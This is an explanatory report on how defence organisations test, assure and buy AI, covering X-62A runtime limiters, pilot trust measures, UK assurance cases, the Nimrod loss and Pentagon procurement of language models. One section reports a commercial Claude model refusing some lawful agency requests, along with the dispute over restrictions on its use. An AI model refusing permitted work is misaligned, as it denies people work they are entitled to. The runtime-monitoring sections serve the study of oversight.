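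None of these arrangements showed whether a squadron should rely on the AI in combat. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a planned formation flight with a neural network, describes its analysis as a subset of what an operational system would require. The flight was to use scenarios that the team had prepared and simulated beforehand, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

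### Limits as a substitute for proof

Javorsek later set out the logic in a flowchart for flight testers, in the slides for *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022). Testers first ask whether they can predict a system's outputs. If they can't, they ask whether they can bound the outputs "with physical certainty". If they can, the system can fly, and they calculate the risk from the bounds. If they can't, they have to redesign the system or the test.

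A newer experiment on the X-62A shows how such a bound can work. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a limiter that takes over gradually. It needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a measure of how far the aircraft is from each limit, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. The limiter keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre immediately, and finds the smallest margin along that path:

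margin = the smallest distance from any limit during the next *T* seconds of the backup manoeuvre.

It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can safely hold. To take an invented case, a jet is diving through 7,000 feet and the limit is 5,000. If it started to pull up now, it would bottom out at 5,600 feet. Its margin is therefore 600 feet, although it is still 2,000 feet above the limit. The limiter uses the margin to set a number, λ, between 0 and 1, and blends two commands:

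command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

When the margin is large, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1. The mathematics guarantees that the aircraft stays within its limits, provided the model of the aircraft is accurate enough and the backup manoeuvre works.

In 14 scenarios over five flights, the limiter kept the jet within its altitude, position and g-force limits, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human flew the jet, but Singletary and colleagues also intend the method for AI pilots. Alone, 14 successes would support a reliability of only 0.85 at 90 percent confidence, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematics and the aircraft model.

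This approach is strong for dangers that engineers can express as numbers and the aircraft can measure, but much weaker for choosing a target. A limiter can block firing inside a marked area, but a rule against attacking friendly aircraft depends on recognising them, which Patriot's software failed to do in 2003. An AI could stay within every limit on the X-62A and still lose all its fights or shoot at the wrong aircraft.

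### What a trust questionnaire measures

Testers usually find out whether operators trust a system by asking them. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a nine-statement questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), with scores that range from 1 to 7. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists the statements, paraphrased here, under two factors.

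| Understanding: "I understand..." | Performance |
|---|---|
| what the system should do | It helps me achieve my goals |
| its limitations | It performs consistently |
| its capabilities | It performs as it should |
| how it carries out tasks | I am comfortable relying on its information |
| | Its responses rarely surprise me |

Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested TOAST on separate military-affiliated and civilian groups. In both groups, the answers clustered into these two factors, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related concepts. This is good evidence that TOAST measures a consistent attitude, but it does not establish that the attitude is correct, since someone can sincerely claim to understand a system's limitations and be wrong.

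Porter and Fealing then checked whether TOAST predicts what people do. They analysed the choices of 294 online participants, who sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with an automated assistant, Helper, that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. Participants first decided case by case whether to let Helper sort. TOAST scores fell among those with the 60 percent version and held steady among those with the 90 percent version, so the scores reflected Helper's performance.

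In the next stage, participants chose whether to hand over four pictures at a time, with penalties for errors ranging from 1 to 100 points. The researchers measured how strongly each person's choices depended on the penalty and compared this with their final TOAST score. The correlation was −0.03, or practically zero.

This result shouldn't count too heavily against TOAST. The participants earned one or two dollars, and no one's safety was at stake. The average share who chose to sort by hand varied only between 56 and 69 percent across the penalties, which left little variation for any questionnaire to predict. But a buyer who wants to use TOAST scores as evidence of how pilots will behave would need to test pilots and show that their scores are linked to their behavior.

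### Calibrated trust

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue for calibrated trust, which means trusting a system only as much as it deserves. In practice, this means that people rely on a system when it can do the job and not when it can't. Razin and Alexander warn that systems designed to maximise trust will produce over-trust, and that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust.

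In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on trust in dogfighting software, Taylor (2022) borrows a test for poorly calibrated trust. It compares three probabilities of success: the AI's actual probability, the pilot's own, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's.

- Over-trust: estimate of AI > pilot > AI
- Under-trust: estimate of AI < pilot < AI

A pilot's error about an AI's success rate counts as over-trust or under-trust only if it changes who the pilot thinks should fly. For a pilot who succeeds 90 percent of the time, it is over-trust to believe that an AI with a 60 percent success rate succeeds 95 percent of the time, and under-trust to believe that an AI with a 95 percent success rate succeeds only 70 percent of the time. Mistaking a 95 percent success rate for 99 percent is neither, because the AI should fly in both cases.

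The following results are invented. They describe 200 practice engagements in which pilots monitored an AI and could take over from it. The pilots rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each engagement.

| | At medium altitude | Low over the sea | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| AI flew safely throughout | 152 | 24 | 176 |
| AI began a dangerous manoeuvre | 8 | 16 | 24 |
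| Pilot took over in time | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Average trust score | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

The pilots' average trust score of 6.1 out of 7 was justified at medium altitude, where they caught six of the AI's eight dangerous manoeuvres. Low over the sea, the AI flew safely only 60 percent of the time, and the pilots caught two of its 16 dangerous manoeuvres. Reporting the scores separately for each altitude would barely help, because the pilots' trust was only half a point lower over the sea.

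An acceptance criterion based on behaviour might read: "In each set of conditions, pilots shall take over in time in at least 90 percent of the AI's dangerous manoeuvres, and shall interrupt no more than 10 percent of its safe engagements." To demonstrate the first part with 90 percent confidence, pilots would have to take over in time in 22 dangerous manoeuvres out of 22. At medium altitude, where the AI makes one dangerous manoeuvre in every 20 engagements, this would take about 440 engagements. As the AI improves and makes fewer errors, pilots' responses to them become harder to test, so testers would probably have to introduce errors deliberately in a simulator.

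Better displays may help pilots know when to take over. Taylor's team tried showing them the AI's assessment of whether it was on the offensive or defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and its coming turns. Pilots found the offensive or defensive assessment useful, but the chance of winning was hard to compute reliably. Taylor pointed out that a display must sometimes lower pilots' trust in the AI. A programme that had promised rising trust scores would have a reason to leave that display out.

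### Is trust the wrong criterion?

There is a good case for excluding trust from acceptance decisions. Trust is the operator's attitude, so a contractor can raise it with a persuasive briefing or a more confident-looking display without improving the software. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that a system can reassure users merely by appearing transparent. Trust also depends on experience, which goes out of date. If engineers can replace the AI in 14 hours, a pilot's trust may be based on a version that is no longer in use.

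Counting disengagements looks more objective but has a similar weakness. Javorsek noted that developers of self-driving cars track miles per disengagement, and proposed hours per disengagement for combat aircraft. That number rises when the software makes fewer mistakes, but also when pilots stop noticing them. In the invented data, pilots made justified takeovers in 5 percent of engagements low over the sea and 4 percent of those at medium altitude, even though the AI was eight times as likely to do something dangerous over the sea.

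The opposing argument is that even an accurate system has failed if nobody will use it. General Mark Kelly, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, insisted that pilots must be completely satisfied that they can trust uncrewed aircraft before the service buys them in large numbers. Otherwise, he said, pilots would resist the technology. The Army had a similar problem when soldiers preferred their old equipment to IVAS.

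A simple calculation supports Kelly. Suppose pilots succeed in 80 percent of engagements alone and an AI succeeds in 95 percent, but the pilots distrust it and use it only a fifth of the time. Overall, they would succeed in 83 percent of engagements. With a weaker AI that succeeds in 90 percent and that they use nine times in ten, they would succeed in 89 percent. The first AI would score higher in a test of the software alone, even though pilots would do better with the second.

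But this argument supports measuring use, which a trust score indicates only indirectly. Testers can observe whether pilots hand over control, whether they do so in the right conditions and whether the team performs better as a result. The questionnaire can still help explain why pilots don't hand over control. If they reject a good AI, low "understanding" scores suggest that they need more training, while low "performance" scores suggest that they have seen or heard about it failing.

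Some researchers would score the system's trustworthiness rather than users' feelings about it. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, propose checklists for Pentagon testers, with items such as whether end users were involved in the requirements and whether the requirements specify how to monitor the model. The checklists could expose poor preparation early, but a well-documented AI can still fly badly. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) recognize this in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI*. Their scale rates how well developers know a system's performance, so a poor system can score highly if they have measured its faults thoroughly. The score would help a pilot decide when to rely on the system, but the buyer would still have to decide how well it must perform.

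### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force wants more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In early 2026 the Air Force began testing them with mission software from other companies. Collins Aerospace supplied the software for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI, which had taken part in ACE, supplied it for the YFQ-44A.

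The X-62A's tests cover only part of what AI-piloted aircraft will have to do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the X-62A had not tested AI with real sensors, under enemy interference, against uncooperative opponents or on missions other than air combat. Later flights began to test AI with real sensors. Over eight flights, an AI agent made 27 intercepts using an infrared sensor to find its target, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. The Air Force has also modified a group of other F-16s for AI flight tests, and in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of them in Florida.

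The Air Force does not appear to have published thresholds for the software on its new aircraft, such as how often it may break a safety rule or how reliably a supervising pilot must catch its mistakes. Kelly's public condition, "completely satisfied", does not specify how many pilots the Air Force would ask, after how many flights, or with which version of the software. If the aircraft count as autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 will require a senior review, but the directive sets no thresholds either.

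The evidence from ACE's trust experiments may not transfer easily to Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The pilots in those experiments sat in the aircraft that the AI was flying, felt its turns and could take the controls. A pilot supervising Collaborative Combat Aircraft will be in another jet, probably with several of them to watch. Without a safety pilot on board, safety will have to depend more on enforced limits, although a crash would not kill a pilot.

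PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator experiment closer to this job. Pilots monitored four uncrewed aircraft for errors and then chose one to carry out a strike. In four of the six scenarios, one of the aircraft was unreliable. A buyer could base an acceptance criterion on how often pilots assign the strike to the unreliable aircraft. Pilots who supervise more aircraft will also face faults more often. If each aircraft independently has a 5 percent chance of developing a fault on a mission, a pilot supervising four will face at least one fault on nearly one mission in five.

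## Dependable: assurance cases in British defence

The X-62A team relied on several safeguards together, rather than a single test, to judge its AI safe to fly. An assurance case puts this kind of reasoning in writing so that other people can check it. British forces already used such arguments for aircraft safety, and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) now wants similar arguments and evidence for AI.

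### Claims, evidence and doubts

The best-known type of assurance case is the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Until 1974, British safety law mostly prescribed specific solutions to known dangers, often after an accident. Later law set goals instead, and operators in high-risk industries increasingly identified their own hazards and argued that they controlled them. Offshore oil companies have had to do this since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways a trained model might fail.

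*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into three parts. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument explains why evidence gathered in one set of conditions supports a claim about different conditions. A good case also lists its assumptions and doubts, so that readers know where to challenge it.

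Suppose a navy has an AI that looks for mines in sonar images and wants to send a supply ship through a sandy channel where intelligence officers think an enemy laid ten mines. The main claim is that after two sonar passes, the chance that any mine remains undetected is below 5 percent. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One pass finds at least 90 percent of mines | The AI found 96 of 100 practice mines | Three of the four it missed were partly buried |
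| A second pass finds most of the mines that the first missed | None yet | It may miss the same buried mines |
| The channel resembles the test range | Sonar surveys of both seabeds | A storm may have moved the sand since |
| The ship runs the software that the testers tried | A version check before each mission | None known |

The first claim sets an ordinary threshold, which the test result meets with 90 percent confidence. But the main claim depends mostly on the second row. If each pass finds 96 percent of mines, the chance that at least one of the ten remains after one pass is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. If the second pass makes its errors independently of the first, this falls to under 2 percent. If the second pass always misses the buried mines that the first pass missed, and these are three-quarters of all misses, the chance is still about 26 percent. The same test score is therefore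 consistent with either a safe or a dangerous channel, and the navy can find out which only by running a second pass over buried practice mines.

Other parts of the case need judgment. An oceanographer has to decide whether the two seabeds are similar enough. A commander has to decide whether a 5 percent risk is acceptable, and may reasonably decide differently for spare parts than for medicine that a garrison urgently needs. Small doubts also add up. If the commander is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, there could be as much as a 20 percent chance that at least one is false.

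### What "dependable" means in JSP 936

The MOD's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers systems ranging from target recognition to language models used in human resources. It describes dependability as how much a user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation" of a system in a given context. The level of confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it, and "risk owners", who answer for a risk, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. The MOD chose not to provide a scale of dependability.

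Thresholds are set at the next level down, where each project must define performance targets for its AI in its operating conditions and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces a person or an older system, the project must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. It may be enough to show that the AI is at least as good overall as what it replaces. For the mine detector, this might mean giving the same sonar images to the AI and to experienced operators and comparing the results.

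The directive is fairly specific about evidence. As in the Pentagon's manual, projects must keep the data for independent checks separate from the developers' data. They must test the AI across its operating conditions, including at their limits, and show that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose one skill while it learns another. They must also add any hazards the AI creates to the safety case for the wider system. However, the directive only recommends that projects support their argument that the testing was sufficient.

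The directive acknowledges that engineers often cannot trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it in machine learning, as they usually can in ordinary software. This makes the argument important, because the project has to show that its training method and data together achieve the intent of the requirement.

Who approves a project depends on its level of ethical risk. Minor and moderate risks stay within the service or agency, major ones go to a department-wide committee, and critical ones go to one of the MOD's two most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Officials rate the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place and working as intended. A safeguard that is documented but not implemented could therefore lower both a project's rating and the rank of the person who approves it.

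### JSP 936 in use

When the MOD published the directive, it called it an "aiming point or ideal end state", and a year later most of the progress was organisational. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported that 17 of the ministry's organisations had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers ensure their organisation has suitable rules and checks, and submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. They do not test or certify systems. The ministry described its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage", and the officers all identified a shortage of qualified people as the greatest challenge in their statements. Turning the policy into guidance for particular uses was still "an ongoing task".

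In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a further handbook for people who build, use or supply military AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But the directive's second part, a risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for MOD project teams. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas in which the directive is hard to apply, the first being whether evidence and arguments are adequate. They concluded that the directive is a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and skills, according to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

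Contracts are another weak point. JSP 936 requires projects to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this duty has not yet become concrete contract terms. As written, the duty is too vague for a supplier to price or breach. The same gap exists outside defence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, found that British and EU rules call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

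The MOD does not appear to have published a full assurance case for any AI system, or to have named a system it rejected because the assurance case was too weak. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding its risk owners are.

### The American and European proposals

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a similar US proposal from staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two research organisations. Every case starts from the same main claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims and agree how reviewers will judge them. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case, and keep checking it after fielding.

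The framework's main attraction is that it combines reviews the Pentagon usually runs separately. For example, security testers may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither checks whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. A single argument about the whole robot should expose that gap. Kapusta and colleagues also expect the framework to save time, since developers would not have to repeat tests for each office.

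Like JSP 936, the framework sets no required level of performance or risk for any system. It also assigns no roles, whereas JSP 936 makes risk owners responsible for the judgment and sets levels of approval. Under the framework, developers establish the criteria by which others express their confidence. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case. This definition describes people's trust, so a persuasive case for a bad system could meet it.

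The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is further from an acceptance process. It is a "food for thought" paper by experts from defence ministries, universities and arms companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA. It recommends managing a shift towards "runtime assurance", which includes enforced limits like the X-62A's safety trips. An assurance case could then rely partly on those limits and less on the AI.

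### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in a compartment that the crew could not get to. The aircraft's safety case, which had been in place for about a year and a half, had missed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the extract *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and an MOD project team carried out the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review as saying that the work took nearly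 four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

The Military Aviation Authority regulates British military flying, and its manual lists the main errors made in assurance cases. Each could also occur in one for AI, as the invented examples in the right-hand column illustrate.

| Error in the Nimrod case | A similar error in a case for AI |
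|---|---|
| It relied on a fire detection and suppression system that the compartment did not have | It relies on an operator's check that the operator has no time to make |
| It assumed that crews used the hot pipe only to start the engines, when they used it throughout flights | It assumes daytime use, when crews also use the AI at night |
| It treated the pipe as insulated, although the insulation had gaps | It describes the model that testers tried, not the retrained one |
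| It put fuel leaks from a coupling at one in a million flying hours, despite records of frequent leaks | It uses an error rate from the laboratory, despite errors that users have reported |

The leak rate was already precise, so more numbers would not have fixed the safety case. Someone needed to check the rate against the maintenance records, but the people who flew and repaired the Nimrods at their home base had no part in the work, and few knew that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40 percent of the risks not properly dealt with.

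Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence only for the aircraft and the conditions that produced it, and the RAF had modified the Nimrod for air-to-air refuelling and used it much more heavily since the late 1990s. An AI's record of successful missions is likewise evidence only for the system and the conditions that produced it.

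### Which remedies carry over to AI

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" but wanted the MOD to rename them "risk cases", so that people would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and that the MOD should write them itself, with front-line operators and maintainers playing a major role. The current manual for military aviation still calls them safety cases.

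Most of these remedies apply directly to AI. A mine-warfare crew would know that storms bury mines, and should be able to read the assurance case and correct it. Keeping the case short is harder, since the evidence for a trained model can include millions of images, but the argument can fit on a few pages that cite the data.

Writing the case in-house is the hardest remedy to follow, because the supplier often knows the most about how it trained a model and the MOD is short of experts. A workable compromise is for the supplier to provide evidence while the MOD writes the argument and takes responsibility for the conclusion. JSP 936 tells projects to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they negotiate contracts. Without that access, the MOD would have to rely on the supplier's unverified claims for much of the case, as it did with the Nimrod.

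### Arguing towards a conclusion already chosen

The usual objection to assurance cases is that they let developers decide a system is acceptable and then collect reasons. Haddon-Cave found this in military safety cases generally and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described an "apologetic" version, in which engineers finish a design, discover that part of it doesn't work, and argue that this doesn't matter.

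A fixed threshold is harder to reinterpret after a bad result than an assurance case is. A detector that finds 82 percent of mines has failed a 90 percent requirement, but the writer of a case can respond to the same result by narrowing the claim or adding a safeguard, and reviewers may disagree about whether that is reasonable. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about certifying AI, identifies the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem, since different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict. Thresholds can also be manipulated, as the Navy showed when it chose which of its minehunting vehicle's failures to count. In an assurance case, that scoring rule would at least be a claim that a reviewer could dispute. The best protection is to use both thresholds and an assurance case, and to fix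 the claims, thresholds and grounds for rejection before testing starts.

Independent challenge is the most common answer to the objection, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. Reviewers also need the time, skill and access to examine the system itself and not just the paperwork. An MOD team could measure how well reviewers find errors by planting false statements in a draft case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers probably found about 60% of those too, so the draft had about 15 genuine errors and about six remain.

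Another answer is to require evidence against the main claim. Kelly and John McDermid advised the Nimrod inquiry that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. For the mine detector, this would mean reporting results for buried mines separately. Suppose ten of the 100 practice mines were partly buried, and the AI found seven of those and 89 of the other 90. The case would then need to exclude channels where mines are likely to be buried from its main claim, even though the AI's overall score passed.

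The evidence also has to stay current, which is harder with new kinds of AI. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they suit AI agents, which choose their own tools and sources and remember earlier work. Because of this memory, an agent can change from one week to the next without a software update, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about such systems, but that mature methods could support narrower ones, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission. They recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

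Software can handle some of the record-keeping. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes a civilian tool that produces a new, dated assurance record each time engineers patch a system, which could help with weekly updates. The tool can show what changed, but people still have to decide whether the assurance argument holds.

The assurance case for the mine detector might expire after any software change, after a report of a new type of mine, or when the AI finds fewer than nine of ten practice mines in a monthly trial. If the AI's detection rate fell from 96 to 80 percent, it would pass a single trial 38 percent of the time, but would pass three in a row only about 5 percent of the time. The navy would also have to accept that the case would sometimes expire unnecessarily, because an AI that still found 96 percent of mines would fail about one trial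 in 17. JSP 936 already requires the MOD to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right officials have reviewed it. An expired case could trigger the same withdrawal and review before anyone had seen the system fail on a mission.

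## Buying language models: objectivity, lawful use and speed

An assurance case for a mine detector can be narrow because the detector has one job. The Pentagon is now also buying large language models (LLMs), which have no fixed job. An LLM is software that has been trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. Developers sell much the same model to many customers and replace it every few months.

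The Pentagon offers language models through GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, in December 2025. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data, but the clearance concerns the security of the computing environment, so it is not evidence that the models' answers are correct.

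### What the January 2026 strategy requires

The AI strategy that created the Barrier Removal Board also contains three terms for buying models. The table shows what kind of promise each term is.

| Term | What it is | Deadline | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for "model objectivity" | A property of the model | April 2026 | Scores on a test, once someone has chosen the questions and scoring |
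| "Any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services | A right of the buyer | July 2026 | Read the contract |
| New models in use within 30 days of public release | A delivery schedule | None | Compare two dates |

Of the three terms, only objectivity concerns how a model behaves, and it is by far the hardest to check. A model could meet the lawful-use and speed terms and still give wrong answers. The Department of War made both objectivity and the 30-day schedule "a primary procurement criterion", but gave no rule for choosing between a more objective model and one that arrives sooner.

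The strategy also requires metrics for how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and makes those metrics the main basis for future funding. Usage is easy to count, but like a pilot's trust score, it can be high even when the system is often wrong.

### Measuring objectivity

The strategy bans models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses". It follows a July 2025 executive order on LLMs that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and be politically neutral.

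Truthfulness is fairly easy to test when questions have agreed answers, but the result can still depend on the scoring rule. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 850 right. Model B gets 780 right and 20 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 200. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer has no penalty, A wins by 850 to 780. If a wrong answer loses one point, B wins by 760 to 700. The models tie when the penalty is about 0.54 points. The order's clause on uncertainty suggests that wrong answers should lose points, but it doesn't specify how many.

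Neutrality needs a different test. Testers could write pairs of requests that differ only in which political party they mention, and count how often the model helps with one and refuses the other. This would expose some kinds of bias. But neutrality can conflict with truthfulness, because a truthful model should treat the parties' claims differently when one is true and the other is false.

Many military questions have no agreed answer at the time they are asked. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". For adversary intentions, testers could use past crises whose outcomes are known and check whether events that the model assigned a 70 percent probability happened about 70 percent of the time. These crises would have to be absent from the model's training data. Targeting priorities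 depend partly on what a commander values, so testers could not score them against a single correct answer.

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, was supposed to establish the objectivity benchmarks by 9 April 2026 but does not appear to have published any. Early that year, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose government-defined benchmarks and software for running the same tests on any supplier's model, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. This effort could eventually provide a common test, though not necessarily one for objectivity.

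On 20 October, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued templates for putting the order's principles into contracts. As Harper describes them, they rely on documents from the supplier rather than a test score. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each buying office chooses what the supplier must disclose and can adapt the wording to the purchase, so two offices could demand different evidence for the same model.

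Documents are sensible evidence of compliance with the part of the order that forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, because a developer's instructions to a model might show what the developer intended and a test of the model's answers cannot. But a developer that introduced a bias by accident would have nothing to disclose. The buyer would need a test to find that bias and a threshold for rejecting a model because of it.

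### "Any lawful use"

A lawyer can check whether a contract permits any lawful use, but the model may still refuse some lawful tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To test for refusals, a buyer could give a model 230 varied, lawful requests that the developer has not seen. If the model refused none, the buyer could claim with 90 percent confidence that it accepts at least 99 percent of such requests.

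The clause also doesn't address how well the model performs. A test supports a claim about stated operating conditions, and "any lawful use" is too broad for any test to cover. A buyer that gains this right therefore has to find out for itself which lawful tasks the model can do reliably.

Lawful use can also include uses that current policy forbids. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy did not rescind existing policy on human control of weapons, and warned that commanders might interpret the combination of the two differently. Directive 3000.09 still applies to an autonomous weapon that uses an LLM. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have no contractual grounds to object.

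### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

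On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and formally did so on 3 March. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove the products.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a conflict, and that the company's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also emphasised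 the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. It said its proposals came from knowing how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. But it also said dropping the restrictions would contradict its values, so its objection was not purely technical. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

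The courts have since reached different conclusions in two cases under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once deployed. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

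Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on 25 September. The vote was two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May he had said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

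On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

### Limits in the model, the contract or the law

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On the government version, the safeguards can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The company also could not observe how the Pentagon used Claude or technically enforce the usage policy, so the two disputed restrictions were promises by the Pentagon.

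A limit built into a model applies even to users who have never read the contract, and testers can measure it by counting refusals. But a model often lacks the facts that determine whether a request is lawful. For example, a request to search a set of phone records looks the same whether or not a judge has approved the search.

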